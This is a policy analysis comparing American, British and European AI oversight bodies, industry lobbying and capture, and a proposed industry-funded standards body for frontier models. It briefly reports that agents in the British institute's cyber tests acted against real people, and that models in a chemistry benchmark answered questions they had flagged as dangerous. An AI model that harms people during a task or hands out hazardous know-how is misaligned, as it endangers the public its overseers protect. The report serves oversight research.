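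The capability gap also differs somewhat between the two cases. If the company counts as the overseer under its own commitments, it knows its models better than AISI does and still gets worse grades, which would strengthen the case that design matters. If the public is the overseer, the gap is wider than AISI's, which could instead explain the worse grades.

The two arrangements also depend on each other. AISI can test models because companies agree to it, so the grades it received partly reflect their cooperation. The arrangements differ in much besides design, since one is a public institute that gives advice and the other is a set of private promises about products. We can't tell which difference produced the better grades from a single pair graded by one person.

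Where the capability gap is narrow, the FDA and the sentencing tools make another rough pair, and again the better-designed arrangement shows less strain. Neither pair can show whether a strong design would hold up against a wide gap. Rost suggests that AISI's difficulties point to a level of capability beyond which institutional quality may not be enough. That may be right, but AISI has no statute and no power over developers, so its difficulties could just as easily come from its design.

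No body in the sample both oversees frontier models and has the FDA's legal powers. The EU's AI Office comes closest. It can fine the developers of these models but had no record of doing so when Rost graded the EU's law.

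## The record of the American, British and European AI bodies

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine the developers of frontier models. The American and British institutes have neither this power nor a statutory basis. All three deal with the same models from the same few companies, so the gap in understanding is roughly constant across them while their designs differ, though a body with more staff and earlier access will understand the same model better.

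### The American centre up to June 2026

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards, and did not ask Congress for a law. AI companies voluntarily shared details of their models with the institute.

President Trump cancelled Biden's main executive order on AI on the day he took office in January 2025, but the US AI Safety Institute survived. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and also gave it the job of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. It kept testing models, so up to this point it had been fairly resilient.

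Its position worsened in 2026, once models could carry out serious cyberattacks. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became its head in April, and the White House removed him four days later. Hindustan Times reported that some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. In May the centre had to take down an announcement that it would test models from Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, because the White House was still working on an executive order about such testing.

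Trump signed that order on 2 June. It called for the voluntary scheme under which officials can see a model before launch and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Within about a week, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect. A national security memo from the same period named security officials in its section on AI threats but left out the centre.

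The centre seems to have lost its public role mainly because its subject had become important enough for more powerful offices to want control of it. This does not look like the industry capture Stigler described, since OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre's role and other officials wanted more control over testing. Some of their colleagues complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising the White House on AI, worried instead that an overzealous testing process would slow down new models, whoever ran it.

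### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre, which is part of that department, appears to have tested the model in question only days before it went offline. Its new head, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on what the model could do, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic.

Yet Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. The administration lifted the controls around the end of the month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The centre had just as little influence when the administration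 delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and later approved it.

The American government quickly restrained a frontier model, using export-control powers that were older than the idea of an AI testing institute. The officials who held those powers worked in the same department as the officials with the expertise, but nothing required them to consult those experts.

A simple rule could have connected the centre's findings to the government's decisions. For example, Congress could have required the Commerce Department to obtain a written assessment from the centre before restricting a model or lifting a restriction. It is hard to judge from outside whether such an assessment would have led to a better decision on Mythos, because the centre had stopped publishing and outsiders cannot compare its findings with what the government did.

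### New names and a new reporting line

Fall resigned in July after three months in the job, and Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found that no reason had been given. The head of NIST has also been acting director since then. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports.

By late October the centre had adopted the term "super intelligence" in its name, becoming CAISSI. The change probably came from an executive order of 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order directs federal agencies to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026). There is no sign that the new name changed the centre's work.

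Some of that work still reaches the public through a partner. On 28 October Scale AI, a company that builds tests and other infrastructure for AI, released a chemistry test called DualChem that it had developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the test has 600 questions about procedures that could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models usually answered even the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous, and whether they answered did not depend on how they rated the risks and benefits.

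The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale keeps the questions secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. DualChem therefore adds to what the centre can do. But the government stopped publishing its own assessments of particular models in June, and Scale can publish a test without the government resuming them. Scale also has a conflict of interest, since Meta, which develops frontier models, bought a 49% stake in it in 2025.

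The centre's informal reporting line to a White House office became public in November, when ABC News carried an Associated Press report based on two anonymous former officials.

Critics say the new reporting line makes the centre less independent. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, objects more broadly to the administration treating model safety as a national security matter, which he says favours secrecy and sidelines harms to privacy, consumers and civil rights. Others think being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

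The second reading has some merit. When the centre was formally further from the White House, the decision on Mythos went ahead largely without it, and the distance did not protect its head or its reports. The British institute, whose chief technology officer advises the prime minister, has also benefited from being close to the head of government. But it still publishes, so outsiders have some chance of noticing if political pressure changes its conclusions. The American centre is now close to the White House but does not publish, and until that changes the critics have the better case.

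Trump later dismissed Cairncross for lacking cybersecurity credentials and replaced him with Kirsten Davies, formerly head of cybersecurity at Unilever, according to Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*. The order to stop publishing might have ended with his departure if it had been one official's project. Whether the reports return under Davies would help show how deep the policy goes.

### The Super Intelligence Force

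Trump announced his Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. It reports to him and to Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. None of the four works for the Commerce Department, where the AI testers work.

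The Force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to report, until mid-February 2027. At the meeting, it agreed to commission the president's science advisers to study AI risks. It discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). That week its leaders had warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports, and Michael is to build a system for receiving incident reports.

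The charter reportedly includes the question of whether companies should have a legal duty to report security breaches. Until they have one, the Force depends on the companies' cooperation and on whatever pressure a president can apply. The one-page accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September depends on the same things. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary promise to adopt internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. The administration has not said how it will check that the companies keep that promise.

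The Force's one clear strength as an oversight body is that its leaders can get a president's attention. Its design is poor in most other respects, with no statute, a short deadline and no testing staff of its own. It could make up for some of this by using the centre's evaluations, and the report due in February will show whether it did.

### What Congress has offered

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would put the American centre into law. Its sponsor is Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman and computer engineer. The House Science Committee unanimously approved it in the last week of June 2026, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

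The bill would allow $20 million a year for the centre. Obernolte himself believes it needs about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He proposed that amount in an amendment but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the exact figure. Transformer's sources give another reason, a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, currently $20 million. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the committee in July that the centre could use more resources, partly because the specialists it needs can easily earn more in the private sector.

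Even a $20 million authorisation would only permit the spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year. It gave the centre $10 million in each of the three fiscal years to 2026, while the models the centre had to test became far more capable. The Office of Technology Assessment lost its funding in 1995 even though the statute that established it remained in force.

The bill also orders a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers and national security experience, because the main mission of NIST's parent, the Commerce Department, is economic growth.

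By mid-September the bill had not moved much further. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the AI bills passed by the Science Committee had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped to combine them with others for a vote in December. Bills lapse if they do not become law before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, and their supporters then have to reintroduce them.

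Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers of that Congress, having won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November's elections, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, had said she would support $100 million for the centre. The Democrats could demand the centre's unpublished reports, but they lack the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, so any statute would still need Trump's signature or some Republican votes.

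A second bill would give the main job to the National Security Agency instead. The American AI Security Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to let the agency examine powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations. MeriTalk reports that the developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline.

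This deadline would make the strength of the law depend on the size of the agency's staff. Under Gottheimer's bill, an overworked agency that had not finished testing a model would lose the power to stop it, whereas the FDA's rules for new drugs make a company wait if its evidence is incomplete. The deadline would protect companies from endless delay, which is a reasonable aim, but Congress would need to fund enough testers for the busiest month of the year.

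New York State has started its own testing programme, based at Binghamton University. More than 80 scientists will contribute, using computers from a $500 million partnership between the state and private organisations. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that they will be able to study only what companies disclose publicly. The programme adds some redundancy because it could publish findings that a White House would prefer to keep quiet, but it cannot replace a federal institute that sees models before release.

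### The British institute

Britain's institute began as a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up in 2023 with £100 million. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, the same month as its American counterpart. It survived the change of government when Labour won the July 2024 election.

Labour had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but the institute still has no statute. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. People worried about discrimination by AI systems lost an official tester. But the narrower remit seems to have done little harm to oversight of frontier models, since most of the institute's work already fitted it.

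The British institute's influence shows up in documents that companies publish about their own models. OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the institute found, but none that the American centre found. This evidence is suggestive but imperfect, because the American centre may have reported problems privately and companies decide which findings to mention.

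The British institute contributes to regulators' work and cooperates with the National Cyber Security Centre, which defends the country against cyberattacks. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. The institute recruited its interim director from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. In the United States, by contrast, security officials took over some of the American centre's role.

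The closest thing to a test of the British institute's independence in practice came in August 2026, when it published an account of how agents in its July cyber tests had acted against real people. An institute under a minister's tight control might have kept such an embarrassing accident secret. But this was a weak test, because the mistake was the institute's own and disclosing it threatened no large British interest.

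### Six times or eight times?

The British budget is reported as both almost six times and about eight times the American one. The two ratios are compatible because only the lower one includes the American centre's $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years.

The British institute has put its own funding at £66 million a year. At $1.33 to the pound, that is about $88 million.

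| American figure | Amount a year | British budget as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Money from Congress | $10 million | 8.8 |
| With half the loan | $15 million | 5.9 |
| H.R. 9363, if Congress provided all of it | $20 million | 4.4 |
| Obernolte's preferred amount | $100 million | 0.9 |

The remaining difference from "one-eighth" is small enough to come from rounding or the exchange rate.

The British institute also has more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer. With nearly six times the money, it can spend up to about twice as much per person on salaries, computing or outside contracts. This matters because both institutes compete for staff with companies that pay far more than either government.

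### The European AI Office

The European Commission set up its AI Office by an internal decision in January 2024. The AI Act, which came into force that August, gave the Commission powers over general-purpose models, and the office exercises them. A future Commission could therefore reorganise the office's staff, but it would need new legislation to give up its duty to supervise these models.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to document how they built a model and publish a summary of its training data, among other things. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

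A threshold set at a fixed number of calculations could easily become obsolete as developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold without new legislation, which shows that a body with firm legal powers can still revise part of its own rules.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose a fine for refusing information or access to the model alone, which neither the American nor the British institute can punish. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

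In the year before enforcement began, the European AI Office relied mainly on a code of practice drafted by independent experts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which applies to them whether or not they sign.

The office said in 2025 that it had more than 125 staff, a large number compared with the American centre's. Only some of them can work on the safety of frontier models, because the office also handles other parts of the Act, research funding and the promotion of European AI.

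The EU has also postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which cover uses such as recruitment, credit and policing. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved their start date from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028.

The Commission justified the delay mainly by arguing that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and many countries had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. Companies had also lobbied hard for more time. Slow preparation is part of the capability gap, while yielding to lobbyists would be a political failure, but either could have led to the same postponement.

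The Omnibus did not change when the duties for frontier models began. In its proposal, the Commission also asked to supervise certain AI systems directly when the same company had built both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. The reform therefore weakened one part of European oversight, at least for a time, but could strengthen the AI Office. Because the rules were in a statute, the Commission needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to change them. This made the change slower and more public than the instruction that silenced the American centre, but did not prevent it.

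### The three bodies side by side

| | American centre | British institute | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | None in statute; part of NIST in the Commerce Department | None in statute; part of the science and technology department | Internal decision of the Commission; the AI Act provides its powers |
| Powers over developers | None of its own | None of its own | Can demand information, evaluate models, order changes or withdrawal, and fine |
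| Annual budget | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan | About £66 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British number | More than three times the American number | More than 125 in 2025, across all its tasks |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | A legal right, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Publication | No model assessments since June 2026; a partner published a test in October | Still publishing in December 2026 | Guidance for developers and the code of practice |
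| Changes of name or mandate | Renamed in 2025 and 2026; new duty to oppose burdensome foreign rules | Renamed in 2025; remit narrowed to security | No change of name; the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules |

All three bodies belong to departments that also promote their country's or region's AI industry. This arrangement worked badly in Japan's nuclear ministry and at the Minerals Management Service, and it may yet cause problems for the AI bodies. But because they share it, it cannot explain why the British institute has fared better than the American centre.

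### Why the American and British records differ

Neither institute has a statute, so the lack of one cannot explain the difference between them, but a statute could still have helped. If Congress had required the centre to publish its assessments, with an exception for dangerous details, Cairncross could not lawfully have blocked publication with an instruction. The comparison shows only that an institute can do well without legal protection while its government wants it to.

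Money accounts for some of the contrast. An institute with several times the budget and staff can test more models more thoroughly, which may be why its findings appear in the companies' documents. But money does not explain the events of June 2026 well. The American centre had finished assessments it could have published, and it stopped publishing because officials told it to. A budget of $100 million would have let it finish more assessments, but it would still have had to withhold them.

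The two institutes' positions in government explain more. The American centre is a small unit within an agency of a department, and in 2026 it had to compete with offices much closer to the president. The British one has direct links to the prime minister's office and the security agencies, but these are mostly personal and depend on who holds a few jobs. If Leung left and a new prime minister chose an adviser from elsewhere, the institute could lose much of its influence even if the rules stayed the same.

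The British institute's money and position both depend on political support. Ministers of both main parties have presented it as a national achievement, and they can do so at little political risk. Apart from London-based Google DeepMind, the leading developers it tests are mostly American firms without a comparable British base. In the United States, an unwelcome finding can affect some of the country's most valuable companies, its rivalry with China and a president's standing with technology executives. A British government with as much at stake might treat its institute less generously.

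Trump's administration tolerated the American centre for more than a year and began to interfere seriously when models such as Mythos became a matter of national security. Similarly, in Laffont and Tirole's model, nobody has a reason to influence an agency until it can find something that matters. More capable AI may therefore threaten an oversight body both by making models harder to evaluate and by making the body's conclusions worth controlling. The British institute has faced the first problem but has not clearly faced the second.

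Two institutes are too few to rank these causes, and their countries also have different constitutions and political parties. But the capability gap alone cannot explain why one institute lost its public voice and the other kept it, because both faced much the same models. At some higher level of capability, the gap might still become too wide for either institute to handle.

### How far events have tested the EU's powers

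By December 2026 the Commission's power to fine model developers was four months old. That is too short for a disputed case to have gone through an investigation, a hearing and an appeal, which would be the most important test of the power.

The Commission also enforces the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. It opened formal proceedings against Musk's platform X under that law in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, in its first such decision. If a case against an AI developer took as long, and the length of task that models can complete doubled every four months, the model in dispute would probably be off the market by the end, and the best models could do tasks 64 times as long as when the case began.

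Fines can still influence companies long before anyone pays one. A developer that expects the Commission to act may hand over documents or fix a problem at the first request. The Commission need not announce such requests, so it may be hard for the public to tell whether the law is working. A better early indication would be a developer granting access it had previously refused, or changing a model in Europe after an official evaluation.

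The European Commission will face political pressure when it enforces the AI Act. Most of the companies are American, and the Trump administration has treated European digital rules as an attack on American business. In December 2025, weeks after the Commission fined X, the administration barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States. The AI Act gives the Commission a strong legal basis for fining an American AI developer, but the Commission will also have to decide whether a fine is worth a dispute with Washington.

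## Evidence on industry influence and industry-run oversight

Other officials, more than companies, seem to have silenced the American centre. But AI companies have strong reasons to influence the bodies that oversee them, and some have offered to pay for oversight or run it. Most contact between companies and officials happens in private, so researchers have to rely on interviews, spending records and a few documented negotiations.

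### What 17 interviews found

In January and February 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 interviews about industry influence on American AI policy. They spoke to congressional staff, academics, think-tank experts and grantmakers, and left out anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a list of ways in which companies can influence policy and said which mattered most. These came up most often:

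| Channel | What it involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or computing power that steers research | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts, or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials deferring to executives' expertise or fame | 7 |
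| Media capture | Sponsored articles, joint events and friendly contacts | 7 |

Companies can turn a capability gap into political influence by setting the agenda. A former congressional staffer said in an interview that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. An official who agrees to debate on technical details will usually lose, even when the real dispute is about how much risk the public should bear.

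Most interviewees feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, the danger Stigler's theory emphasises. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

The interviews show what informed outsiders noticed, which is weaker evidence than a record of what changed a law. Showing interviewees a list of channels may have prompted them to name those channels. The researchers also recruited partly through their own contacts, and people inside the companies might have answered differently. A channel that 15 people mention could still have less effect than one too discreet for anyone to notice.

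*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined whether companies swamp US regulators with technical evidence in public comments. It covered 2,664 comments from companies, universities, campaigners and others on 40 proposed AI rules or requests for information. Companies cited fewer sources than other commenters did in comments of the same length, though they would be expected to cite more if they were swamping regulators with evidence. Universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and more legal sources.

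The researchers find little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies control what regulators know. But counting citations misses private meetings, and a company's most persuasive evidence may be an unpublished test that nobody else can cite. Comments may also affect rules less than they appear to. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

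### Lobbying, elections and jobs

Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The companies that build frontier models have since increased their lobbying spending. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter of 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives third-quarter figures of $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI.

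Older technology companies still spend far more on lobbying. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). The campaign group Issue One counted 111 lobbyists paid by Google's parent, Alphabet, in the second quarter.

The American testing centre receives $2.5 million a quarter from Congress. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent almost 50% more than that on lobbying in the third quarter, and Meta alone spent more than twice what the centre receives.

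These totals cover every subject a company raises and do not show what the company wanted. Companies often disagree. Anthropic has argued for tighter limits on exports of advanced chips, which Nvidia sells and wants to export, yet both companies' spending counts as AI lobbying. Anthropic also lobbied on AI safety standards in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), but the total does not show whether it wanted those standards to be stricter or looser.

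Election spending is easier to interpret because the groups say which side they are on. Most of it goes through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest pro-industry network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It supports faster AI deployment and opposes rules that differ from state to state. Anthropic supports groups on the other side.

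UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, relaying figures from CNBC, gives these amounts for the 2026 elections up to 20 October:

| | Primaries | General election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's network | About $26 million | About $8 million |
| Groups that want stronger safeguards | $32.1 million | $6.9 million |

Groups that wanted stronger AI safeguards spent more on elections than groups that opposed regulation, though much of their money also came from an AI company with its own commercial interests. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation, but this is not true of election spending.

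Spending by AI-backed committees did not reliably win elections. In a New York primary, Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, who had written a state AI safety law. An Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million supporting him, but he lost, 35% to 39%. In November, two pro-industry committees spent $4.8 million on Darlene Graham's Senate campaign in South Carolina, and she also lost (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost.

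These defeats are poor evidence that the spending had no effect. Republicans did badly across the country in November, for reasons that may have had little to do with AI. The spending may also influence politicians who are never targeted. A state legislator who saw a committee spend $8 million against Bores might decide not to write a similar law.

In Stigler's theory, industries get the policies they want because voters are not paying attention. Voters may be starting to pay attention to AI. In a CNBC survey, 52% of registered voters said companies should pause work on advanced AI until Congress passes rules, and 32% said the work should continue. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties.

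People also move between companies and the bodies that oversee them. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the British institute, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year. In the other direction, Jade Leung worked at OpenAI before joining the British institute, and Collin Burns left Anthropic to head the American centre, a post he held for four days.

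A few examples cannot show how common such moves are or whether they change anyone's decisions. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* reports that research on other industries is mixed. Some studies find that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, perhaps because toughness is a sign of competence. But there is evidence that commissioners who later take industry jobs become friendlier to industry in their last year in office.

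### When influence becomes capture

Wei and colleagues count a policy as capture only if it harms the public interest and results from industry influence. This definition excludes bad rules that officials devised by themselves and good rules that a company suggested.

Both conditions are difficult to prove. In the study's 17 interviews, people named 14 different goals for AI regulation, including innovation, privacy and preventing harm. People will therefore disagree about whether a rule that sacrifices some innovation for safety is sensible or a sign of capture.

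The second condition requires knowing what officials would have done without the lobbying. Suppose companies make 100 requests, and a regulator that would have granted 30 of them anyway grants 36 after heavy lobbying. A researcher who counts successful requests will attribute all 36 to lobbying, although it changed only six decisions. Some of those six changes may also have improved the rules.

Some researchers define capture more broadly. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues identified 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms. The most common included shaping public debate and evading or stretching the law in areas such as copyright and privacy. The count gives an idea of how many methods companies use, but not of how often those methods worked. Also, a company that breaks copyright law has not necessarily captured the office that enforces it.

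A regulator can make capture easier to detect. Peru's telecommunications and energy regulators publish a table of the comments they receive, with their reasons for accepting or rejecting each one. Canada's energy regulator pays non-profit groups and individuals to prepare evidence, so that companies are not the only ones who can afford to. An AI testing body could do both. If it changed a finding after a developer objected, it could publish the objection and the new evidence, or at least record them where a legislative committee could see them. A change made without new evidence would then be a reason for suspicion.

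These measures work only if the oversight body has someone who can judge the evidence. Von Knebel argues that regulators without enough staff or money come to depend on companies for information and sometimes for people. A company's expertise can help officials, but relying on it is dangerous if they can't check it.

### Who helped to write Europe's code

Successive drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models can be compared, which is rarely possible with such documents. The AI Office began the work in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere. Independent experts led four working groups and produced three drafts before the final text. It was published in July 2025, more than two months late.

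All participants could comment in writing, but model developers also had separate workshops with the experts in charge. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, objected that this was privileged access. The workshops had a practical purpose, since the developers would have to carry out the code's requirements and knew most about what was feasible. But campaigners did not have an equal opportunity to respond to what the companies said there.

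The first draft of the code included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks they might consider. Under the final code, developers are to consider fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but the code lists only four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

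This could be a concession to industry, or it could follow from the AI Act. The Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler models can also discriminate. The final code still expects outside evaluation of many models, even though Google and Meta had criticised this. The drafts show that the rules changed, sometimes towards the companies' position, but not why they changed.

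An earlier group, the EU's expert group on AI ethics, was more obviously imbalanced. Von Knebel notes that only four of its 52 members were ethicists. The group removed its proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens, and produced what industry representatives called a "positive vision". Even so, others praised its guidelines as the best in the world.

### A self-regulator for frontier models

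In early 2024 none of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought that companies were trying to capture policy through the structure of the institutions that would oversee them. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such an institution in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He called for an American standards body to test frontier models.

His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American brokerage firms. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join. They pay for FINRA through fees, and it can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves most of its rules.

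Hassabis claims that AI is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it, and that commercial and international competition leaves too little time to fix the problem. He told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic's Mythos was a "warning shot" and that handling each release separately was not sustainable (*DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*, 2026).

The standards body would decide which models count as frontier by setting minimum scores on a group of tests. Models that score below the minimum would be exempt. At first, developers would submit frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the method had been shown to work, a model would have to pass before its developer could sell it in the United States. The body would look for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception. It would update the tests perhaps every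 three months.

Industry would provide most of the money because, Hassabis argues, the body needs specialists who could earn high salaries elsewhere and enough computing power for large tests. Developers would help design the first tests, but the body should later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. In a serious enough situation, it could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

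This is one of the stronger proposals for addressing the capability gap. It would give testers more money than Congress has been willing to provide and let them revise tests without new legislation. It would also legally require access that is now voluntary.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within about a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with the direction but wanted a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models, like the one that regulates aviation. The rivals may agree because they all see the danger, or because they all prefer a body they pay for to one they don't. Their behaviour when the tests become compulsory, or when one of their models fails, would be better evidence than their first reactions.

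Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, think a FINRA-style body could work, but its success depends on the answers to five questions the proposal leaves open. They wrote for the think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, and two of them had been senior AI officials at the National Security Agency and NIST.

| Question | Why it matters | Their remedy |
|---|---|---|
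| Independence | Companies would pay the people who judge them | Keep standards, testing tools and evaluations separate; use no industry money to write the standards |
| National security | Findings could be secret, and spies would target the body | Agree the levels of secrecy before the first sensitive finding; let a small cleared group share intelligence without writing the tests |
| Legitimacy | Allies and the public may distrust a body that industry funds | Reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups; protect money for work on rights and privacy |
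| Access and talent | Developers now decide what testers see, and employ most of the experts | Put multiyear funding and access in one agreement, including access to unreleased models; build careers in evaluation |
| Measurement | Tests go out of date, and nobody knows how far to trust them | Certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single test result; state the uncertainty |

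Industry funding has been compared to bond issuers paying for their own credit ratings, a practice that made Standard & Poor's ratings more generous when the agency adopted it. The comparison fits only partly, because a bond issuer can switch agencies, but a developer could not if one body tested every developer. In Gujarat, auditors became more honest when a central fund paid them and factories could no longer choose them. A single standards body could have both features.

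The danger would come from companies acting together, or from one large contributor. If five developers each paid a fifth of the budget, any of them could threaten to remove 20% of it after an unfavorable report. In the voluntary phase, that developer could also withdraw its models. The proposal to put funding and access in one long-term agreement addresses this, because a company could not quietly withdraw its money or its models.

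Nguyen and colleagues are less clear about where the other money would come from. If industry may not pay for the standards, Congress or private donors must, and Congress has so far given the American centre little. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that institutions such as RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified work, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights group, could carry out the evaluations together. This would bring in expertise that companies do not control, but those institutions would need many new staff and a lot more computing power.

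FINRA's history gives some reason for caution. After Allen Stanford's financial fraud came to light in 2009, a review that FINRA commissioned found that its examiners had missed chances to investigate him. In 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. A private AI body that tried to block a model might likewise have to wait for a government agency to agree, and that agency would need its own experts.

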